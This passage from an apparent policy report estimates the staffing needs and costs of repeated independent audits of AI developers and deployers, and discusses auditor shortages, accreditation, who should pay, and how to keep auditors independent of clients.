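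An auditor with enough staff for the yearly average can also be short of people in busy months. Suppose that three of the five developers release a model in the same month. The event reviews take 1,800 hours, monitoring takes about 217, and a twelfth of the year's deep audits takes 1,250, for a total of 3,267 hours. Each person has about 125 chargeable hours a month, so the auditor needs 26 people but has only 20. It will have to postpone deep audits, rush reviews or bring in subcontractors who already have security clearance and contracts.

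The estimate leaves out the auditor's own security staff, managers and recruiters. Four or five of them would bring the payroll to about 25.

### Existing evaluators

Twenty-five people would be a large team by the field's standards. The AI Security Institute is one of the biggest public bodies testing AI, with over 100 technical staff according to its home page. It has £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

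Non-profits have grown quickly. METR reported an operating budget of around $8.2 million in 2025, according to *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, its page on the charity-data site Impala. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Epoch AI received a $22.7 million grant in October.

None of these budgets measures audit capacity. The AI Security Institute also does research, advises ministers and awards grants. It has no regulatory power. METR's new funding will also pay for research, and the commitments may cover several years. Anyone planning an audit requirement should ask each body how many hours it could spend on audits next year.

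### The European Commission's experience

The European Commission publishes unusually detailed accounts of the cost of supervising large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The table combines figures from its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)150* (2025) and *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2026). The last three rows cover only supervision funded by platform fees, which is over 90% of the total.

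| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | €50.1 million | €46.1 million |
| Staff recruited during the year | 51 | 80 |
| Full-time equivalent staff | about 81 | about 138 |
| Spending on staff, against forecast | €12.6 million of €19.4 million | €21.2 million of €29.2 million |
| Other spending, against forecast | €33.2 million of €25.8 million | €21.4 million of €29.0 million |

Recruits arrived later than planned in both 2024 and 2025, and the Commission spent 35% less on staff than forecast in the first year and 28% less in the second. In 2024 it spent €7.3 million more than planned on contractors, computing and other services, which used up the savings on staff. In 2025 it underspent on these services as well as on staff, and had €15.7 million left over.

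Total spending fell in 2025 even though the number of staff rose by 70%, so a budget can be a poor guide to capacity. Someone who joins in July can provide at most 750 chargeable hours that year, and fewer once training time is deducted. Because of hiring delays, an auditor who promises a full programme from January should be recruiting by the previous spring.

By the end of 2025 the Commission supervised 24 platforms and search engines, with nearly six full-time staff for each. That is more than the four people per developer in the estimate above, even though outside firms conduct the yearly audits. The work of the Commission's staff includes sending requests for information (more than 80 in 2025) and running formal investigations. A government that makes AI audits compulsory will likewise need its own staff to read the reports and act on them.

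The Commission spent an average of about €153,000 per full-time post on staff, including overheads. At that rate, 20 auditors would cost €3.1 million a year. Two-thirds of the posts went to contract staff, who cost just over half as much as permanent officials, so an auditor that needs senior AI engineers should budget for considerably more.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at most nuclear power plants. They have an office on site and can enter without notice. The plant's staff are not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Regional offices send specialists for subjects the residents can't cover alone.

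Two residents at each of five AI developers would take ten people, half the team of 20 in the basic estimate. They would learn how the company works day to day, hear about changes before the formal notice arrives, and know whom to ask after an incident. They could also do much of the governance work in the deep audits, so the auditor would need fewer than ten extra people.

Other parts of the arrangement don't carry over. Nuclear inspectors work for the government and have a legal right of entry, while METR's team is at Anthropic by agreement. A plant has one site, a design that changes slowly, and a licence with detailed operating limits, whereas an AI developer may have engineers in several countries, change its product every week, and have no comparable set of limits. An inspector walking through a plant might see a leaking valve, but a weakened safety filter can't be seen that way in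 an office, so residents at an AI developer would need access to the code and logs more than a desk.

### The shortage of auditors

People who can test frontier models can also get jobs building them. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the AI Security Institute earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. An auditor that relies on such people needs good records and overlapping appointments, or it will lose years of knowledge about a developer each time someone leaves.

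Elizabeth Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, explains that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for talent, and rising pay at those companies makes its hiring depend partly on fundraising. Häggström, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a METR view that independent evaluators are "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

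METR has an interest in saying so, and Barnes asks for donations in the post. The Commission's accounts are more neutral evidence, because the Commission had the money and still couldn't fill jobs on time. But it recruits through official procedures, and many of its new staff were lawyers and policy officers, so its delays don't prove a shortage of AI engineers.

On the basic assumptions, auditing all six companies that signed the White House accord would take only about 24 people. But few people combine technical skill, permission to see secrets and independence from the companies. Many experts own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings.

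That rule can be expensive to follow. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the AI Security Institute, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was heading for $900 billion. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

The need for independence also limits how far an audit firm can specialise. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. A firm with five equal clients would exceed either limit, because each provides 20% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest either setting a higher limit for frontier AI or having firms take on other work, which could include audits of ordinary systems such as the ranking tool.

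### Training more auditors without lowering standards

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. This could expand the supply of auditors fairly quickly, because a penetration tester could qualify to examine a developer's security without having to learn biology. They also want an oversight body that can inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation, and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

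Any accreditation scheme may measure courses and paperwork rather than auditing skill, so a practical examination would be more convincing. The oversight body could give a new team a system with 20 planted faults, realistic records and a few evasive interviewees, then count how many faults the team finds and how many it reports that don't exist. Established auditors should take the same examination, since nobody knows how well they would do either.

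New auditors also need experience on real audits. They can start by repeating part of an experienced team's tests and comparing the results. This takes up experienced staff's time, so an auditing organization already working at full capacity can't train anyone. Reserving one hour in ten for training would raise the basic team from 20 people to 22.

Governments can help by matching new requirements to the number of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to monitor auditors' capacity when they introduce audit requirements, and to pay for training or encourage new firms if too few auditors dominate. Illinois has given the market until January 2028 to supply enough auditors. If there are too few by then, it would be better for them to examine fewer claims properly and list the omitted ones in the report than to check every claim quickly.

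## What repeated audits cost developers, and who pays

A year of continuous auditing would cost a frontier developer roughly $2.7 million, and about two-thirds of that would go to the auditor. The total is about 0.5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and about 0.005% for one with $50 billion. These estimates use assumed hourly rates because hardly anyone has published what AI audits cost, and most of the available numbers come from companies that sell audits or groups that oppose regulation.

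### What the money pays for

| Cost | Set-up | Every year |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fees | Choosing an auditor and negotiating the contract | Deep audits, event reviews and monitoring |
| Staff time | Writing down procedures and training contacts | Answering questions, preparing evidence and checking drafts |
| Logs | Building software to record and redact data | Storage, deletion and searches for gaps |
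| Secure access | Accounts, lent computers and a reading room | Security checks and technical support |
| Computing | A separate test environment | Test runs, and keeping old versions available |
| Repairs | None before the first findings | Corrections and new tests |
| Delay | None before the first review | Income lost while a release waits |

Storing logs is usually cheap. If the ranking tool produced a million log entries a day of 10 kilobytes each, a year's logs would take up 3.65 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, keeping them for another year would cost under $900. A frontier developer with a thousand times as many entries would pay nearly $900,000. For the software firm, the main expense is paying staff to decide what to record and to remove personal details before the auditor sees the logs.

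Repairs should be budgeted separately from audits. If an auditor finds that a hiring tool misreads career breaks, the software firm has to pay to correct it, but the firm already owed its customers a working tool. Including the repair in the price of the audit makes the audit look expensive when the expense came from a badly built product.

A deployer has different costs. The supermarket doesn't pay to test the language model inside the tool, but it has to extract its own hiring records, let the auditor watch recruiters at work, and pay people to read applications if it suspends the tool. It may also have to argue with its supplier. Auditors of New York hiring tools, interviewed for *Auditing Work*, said non-disclosure agreements blocked access to vendors' data. One auditor also reported delays and extra work after the city changed its required measure from an average to a median partway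 through.

### The study behind the EU's estimates

The most detailed official figures come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission before it proposed the AI Act. They listed the tasks each planned requirement would create, estimated the hours using standard tables from Germany's statistical office, and checked the results with experts and companies. Their example is an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop.

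| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total for the five requirements** | **€29,277** |
| Outside examination and certification of one product | €16,800 to €23,000 |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000, once |
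| Maintaining that system | €71,400 a year |

Renda and colleagues expected companies to do some of this work without a law and to get faster with practice, so they cut their compliance estimates for 2025 by about 36%. That would bring the €29,277 down to about €18,700. They excluded fees for outside lawyers and consultants because these vary too much between companies. Their figures for testing were especially uncertain. Comparable products cost between €100 and €1 million to test, with an average of €10,000, and experts thought that average might be too low for AI.

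The industry's total compliance cost became a political argument. Renda and colleagues put it at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion worldwide in 2025, assuming that the rules covered a tenth of AI products. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated €10.9 billion a year for European businesses alone. Part of the gap comes from the cost of quality management systems. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that the think tank's analyst included this cost and that Commission staff called doing so misleading, saying that most AI companies already had such systems. The analyst also said that the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk.

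Neither forecast has been properly tested, because both were for 2025 and the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. A 2025 industry study by the German AI Association, cited in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, put yearly operating costs at €300,000, which is higher than the 2021 estimate for upkeep. Over two-thirds of that was for certification.

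These numbers mostly measure the work of complying with the rules, and none of them is the price of a repeated independent audit. Under the final Act, the maker of a hiring tool can assess its own product without paying an outside examiner.

### Prices in New York and on online platforms

New York's bias audits have a market price, but the evidence for it comes from a company that sells them. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) reports that independent auditors charge about $1,500 to $2,000 for one tool, while large firms often charge tens of thousands of dollars for complex work. Langley's company charges $1,950 and says most competitors publish no price.

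The New York price of $1,950 is no guide to the cost of a broader audit. At $300 an hour, it pays for six and a half hours, which may be enough to calculate selection rates from a clean file, but not to interview recruiters or find out whether the file is complete. An employer can also spend more on obtaining the data than on the audit itself.

There is no good public figure for what platforms pay for the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act. Before the Act passed, officials forecast €55,000 to €545,000 a year for each very large platform. The Commission's internal reviewers had found the assessment of compliance costs in an earlier draft "insufficient" (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2020). At €300 an hour, even the top of the forecast would pay for only about 1,800 hours, less than a third of the time assumed here for a frontier developer.

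Industry figures are much higher but cover much more. *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies*, from CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, puts the Act's direct compliance costs for American firms at $750 million a year, without separating out the audits. Official forecasts can be too low. *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (Truth on the Market, 2025) reports that the Commission expected a related competition law to cost all affected companies combined about €10 million a year, and that Amazon later described its own costs as orders of magnitude higher. But Amazon gave no exact amount and has an interest in making the law look expensive.

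The first audits under Illinois's SB 315 aren't due until 2028, so there is no record yet of what they cost. Anyone budgeting for one has to start by estimating the hours of work it will take.

### A yearly budget for a frontier developer

The basic estimate of auditor time for one frontier developer was 5,920 hours a year. Suppose the auditor charges $300 an hour, and the developer's staff spend half as many hours on the audit, at a cost of $200 an hour. Computing adds $300,000, close to the earlier example of testing old and new versions at four releases. The total is:

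5,920 × $300 + 2,960 × $200 + $300,000 = $2.67 million

All of these rates are assumptions. The table changes them one at a time, except in the last row, where more audits also mean more staff time and computing.

| Assumption | Auditor, $m | Developer's staff, $m | Computing, $m | Total, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 1.78 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 2.67 |
| Auditor charges $150 an hour | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.78 |
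| Auditor charges $600 an hour | 3.55 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 4.44 |
| Developer's staff cost $600 an hour | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.30 | 3.85 |
| Staff spend as many hours as the auditor | 1.78 | 1.18 | 0.30 | 3.26 |
| Event reviews take 240 hours, not 600 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| Two deep audits and eight event reviews | 3.40 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 5.13 |

The auditor's hourly rate affects the cost most. At $300 an hour, an auditor who bills 1,500 hours a year brings in $450,000, which has to cover managers, security staff and unbilled time as well as the auditor's own pay. The European Commission's supervisors of online platforms, who earn public-sector pay, cost only about €100 an hour on the same basis. Companies and certifying bodies told Renda and colleagues that strong demand and weak competition would push prices up in the first years of a new rule, so early AI audits could well cost more than $300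 an hour.

Set-up would add to the first year's cost. If the developer spent $200,000 of staff time on procedures and contracts, and $300,000 on logging software and a secure room, the first-year total would be about $3.2 million. Even the cost in the table's most expensive row is only about 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion.

### The price of waiting

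The budget leaves out delayed releases, which could cost more than everything in it. Suppose a new model would raise the smaller company's revenue by 10%, or $50 million a year. If the review held up the release by two weeks, the company would lose about $1.9 million in sales. Four such delays would cost $7.7 million, nearly three times the yearly budget. With the same 10% increase, the company with $50 billion in revenue would lose about $190 million per delay.

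This overstates the damage, because lost revenue isn't lost profit, many customers will keep paying for the old model, and the developer may need the two weeks for its own tests. If the review stops a harmful release, the delay also saves someone money. Still, each day of delay costs the smaller company about $137,000 in sales, the price of 450 hours of an auditor's time. A developer would probably save more by paying extra to have auditors ready on the agreed date than by choosing the firm with the lowest hourly rate.

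### Why small companies pay relatively more

Much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the developer's size, because the auditor has to read the same kinds of document and run the same tests whether a model has ten thousand users or a hundred million. A developer with revenue of $10 million would spend 27% of it on the full $2.7 million programme. Illinois exempts companies of that size, but a large customer or an insurer could still ask for an audit.

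Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, made a similar argument about the AI Act. According to Voss, an average smaller firm with sales of €10 million and a 10% profit margin would lose 40% of its profit to a quality management system. That matches the top of Renda and colleagues' range for set-up plus the first year's maintenance, about €401,000. From the second year, maintenance alone would take about 7% of the profit. Renda and colleagues also quote a specialist who estimated that setting up such a system in a firm with 100 employees would cost only €80,000 to €160,000. The burden is real, but the 40% loss applies only to the first year and assumes the highest cost estimate.

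The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the 2021 study for calculating only total compliance costs and so missing any disproportionate effect on small firms. That is a little unfair, because the study discusses small firms separately. It found that they more often have to pay outsiders for testing and legal advice, and that the one-off cost of a quality system could deter new companies from developing high-risk AI. However, it does not properly estimate how many would be deterred. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect that some start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might not launch their products.

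Small deployers also have weak bargaining power. If a software firm won't provide data for an audit, a supermarket chain can threaten to change suppliers. The same threat from a single shop would carry little weight, so the shop may pay for hours of an auditor's time and still get an incomplete report.

### Sharing audits and evidence

The biggest saving would come from auditing a model or tool once for all its customers. Suppose a full audit of the ranking tool takes 300 hours, with 240 spent on the tool itself and 60 on how one employer uses it. If 50 employers each commissioned a full audit, auditors would spend 15,000 hours. One shared audit of the tool, plus 60-hour audits of how each employer uses it, would take 3,240 hours, or 78% fewer.

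Renda and colleagues likewise concluded that if a deployer buys a system and doesn't change it, having the developer get it certified once is cheapest. If the deployer retrains it on other data, the examiner probably has to look at both companies' data. New York allows limited sharing, in that an employer that contributes its own data can rely on data a vendor has pooled from several employers.

A mistake in a shared audit can also affect all 50 customers, and pooled data may hide a problem at one employer. If the tool treats women fairly at 49 large firms but not at one small one, the combined selection rates will look normal. Each employer therefore still needs the local part of the audit, and has to confirm that it uses the version and settings that the shared audit covered.

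Developers can save staff time by using the same evidence for several laws. The law firm Cooley notes that developers can meet many of Illinois's disclosure requirements with the system cards they already publish about their models. The same incident log might also serve an auditor in Illinois, a risk report in Europe and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. If staff would otherwise spend 1,000 hours a year collecting the same records again for a second law, reusing them saves $200,000 a year at the assumed rate.

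Reusing records saves less of the auditor's time, because each law requires the auditor to answer a different question about them and some will be out of date by the second audit. Lawyers may also resist wide reuse. Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and the more people receive a document, the harder it is to keep confidential.

Less frequent audits help most when the possible harm is small. By the earlier formula, if an undetected fault did a hundredth as much harm and nothing else changed, the best interval between reviews would rise from 0.3 years to three years.

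Governments often base relief on company size instead, because it is easy to check. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission sought to extend concessions for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones. But a company with 30 employees can sell a tool that ranks a million applicants. It would be better to set audit frequency by the number of people affected and the harm a fault could do, then give small companies money or shared testing facilities to help them meet it. The Commission also blamed late standards and guidance for raising compliance costs. Publishing these on time would help every company without weakening any audit.

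### Who could pay

In most compulsory audits, the audited company pays, which is the simplest arrangement. The EU's rules for platforms define an auditor as an organisation that the audited provider has contracted. New York's employers and Illinois's frontier developers also hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, they may consciously or unconsciously favour the client. They discuss several alternatives, most of which appear in the table, but don't recommend any.

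| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Simple, and uses no public money | The auditor wants the client to hire it again |
| The industry, through a levy | Large companies can carry more of the cost | Companies may fight over the calculation |
| Government | The auditor has no commercial client to please | Depends on yearly budgets and political support |
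| Insurers | They lose money if an audit misses an insured risk | They don't pay for losses above the policy's limit |
| Business customers | They want to know whether the product works | Each would rather let the others pay |
| A fund run by a regulator | The company can't reward or punish the auditor | The fund may choose badly or come under pressure |

Insurers are better suited to funding audits of ordinary, insurable failures than audits of catastrophic risk. They profit from judging risk accurately, but policy limits cap their losses. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $100 million disaster as in a $10 billion one. Insurers also have little reason to care about a rejected job applicant who never makes a claim.

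A levy can shift the burden towards companies that can afford it. Suppose five developers have revenue of $500 million each and a sixth has $50 billion. Auditing all six at the basic rate costs $10.7 million in fees. If each paid for its own audit, the smaller five would pay $1.78 million each. If a levy divided the cost in proportion to revenue, the smaller five would pay about $101,000 each and the largest would pay $10.1 million. The largest would object to paying for its competitors' audits, although the charge would be only 0.02% of its revenue.

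Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges platforms a levy that pays for its supervision but not for the audits. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission charged platforms €58.2 million in 2024, and that no platform's fee can exceed 0.05% of its provider's worldwide profit. A similar cap would be a poor choice for AI, because even a large developer would pay nothing if it made a loss.

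Platforms have repeatedly gone to court over the fee. Meta and TikTok won the first cases because of how the Commission had set the fee, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Both cases are under appeal, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists them among eleven still in progress. Amazon, Google and Zalando have brought others. Yet every provider paid its share of the €54.8 million charged in 2025 on time, and the Commission counts any surplus towards its budget for a later year. It seems a levy can provide steady money even while companies challenge it in court, but whoever designs one for AI should put the method of calculation in the law itself.

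Illinois will also charge large developers a small levy, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as a proportionate share of the state agency's administrative costs. That money could help the agency check the quality of audit reports, but each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor.

### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Evidence from other industries suggests that being paid by the audited company biases auditors, at least when they can skew the result. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Duflo, Greenstone and co-authors. Under the usual system there, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit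 when the true figures were often higher.

The researchers changed the system for a random group of plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and having other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

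The changes were made together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new source of payment. Repeating the measurements may have mattered just as much. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to recheck than an auditor's opinion of a company's safety culture.

The effect of who pays is easier to isolate in credit ratings. In 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie studied the switch in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). They found that Standard & Poor's ratings had been lower than those of its rival Moody's, which already charged issuers, but rose to match them after the switch. The increase was concentrated in bonds where Standard & Poor's had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

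DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), found no sign that financial auditors who earned more from selling other services to a client were less willing to warn that the client might fail. One explanation is that a large accounting firm has a reputation to protect and can face expensive lawsuits. But a new AI auditor with two clients has much less to lose, and no oversight body yet inspects its work.

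These results support taking the choice of auditor away from the developer, even if the developer still pays. Developers could pay into a fund, which could draw each developer's auditor from a list of qualified firms, set the fee in advance and hire a second team to repeat some of the tests. Repeating 5% of the auditor's work would take 296 hours and cost about $89,000 per developer, or 3% of the yearly budget. With so few qualified auditors, a random draw may be impossible for now. The fund could instead offer each developer two or three names, which would at least stop developers from looking for the most lenient firm on the market.

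### Depending on one client

The international code of ethics for accountants limits the share of an audit firm's total fees that can come from any one listed company or other public-interest client to 15%. If a client exceeds that limit for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally give up the client. The limit for other clients is 30%.

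Even a firm that audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other income, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which exceeds the lower limit. At the basic rate, a firm with five frontier clients earns $8.9 million from them. It would need $3 million from other work to bring each client's share of its income down to 15%, or $8.9 million to bring it down to 10%.

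Auditors who also sell advice can face a conflict of interest. Two interviewees in *Auditing Work* found broader advice on responsible AI more profitable than helping with audits, and many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. An auditor who charges a company $2,000 for a bias audit and $50,000 for advice has a strong reason not to upset it. American law bans auditors of listed companies from selling those companies certain other services, and AI auditors could adopt the same rule voluntarily.

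Any limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client should count everything the client provides, including free computing. New firms will need time to comply, since all of an auditor's fees initially come from its first client. They could have three years to get below the limit, and in the meantime publish each client's share of their income and have another auditor review their most important conclusions.
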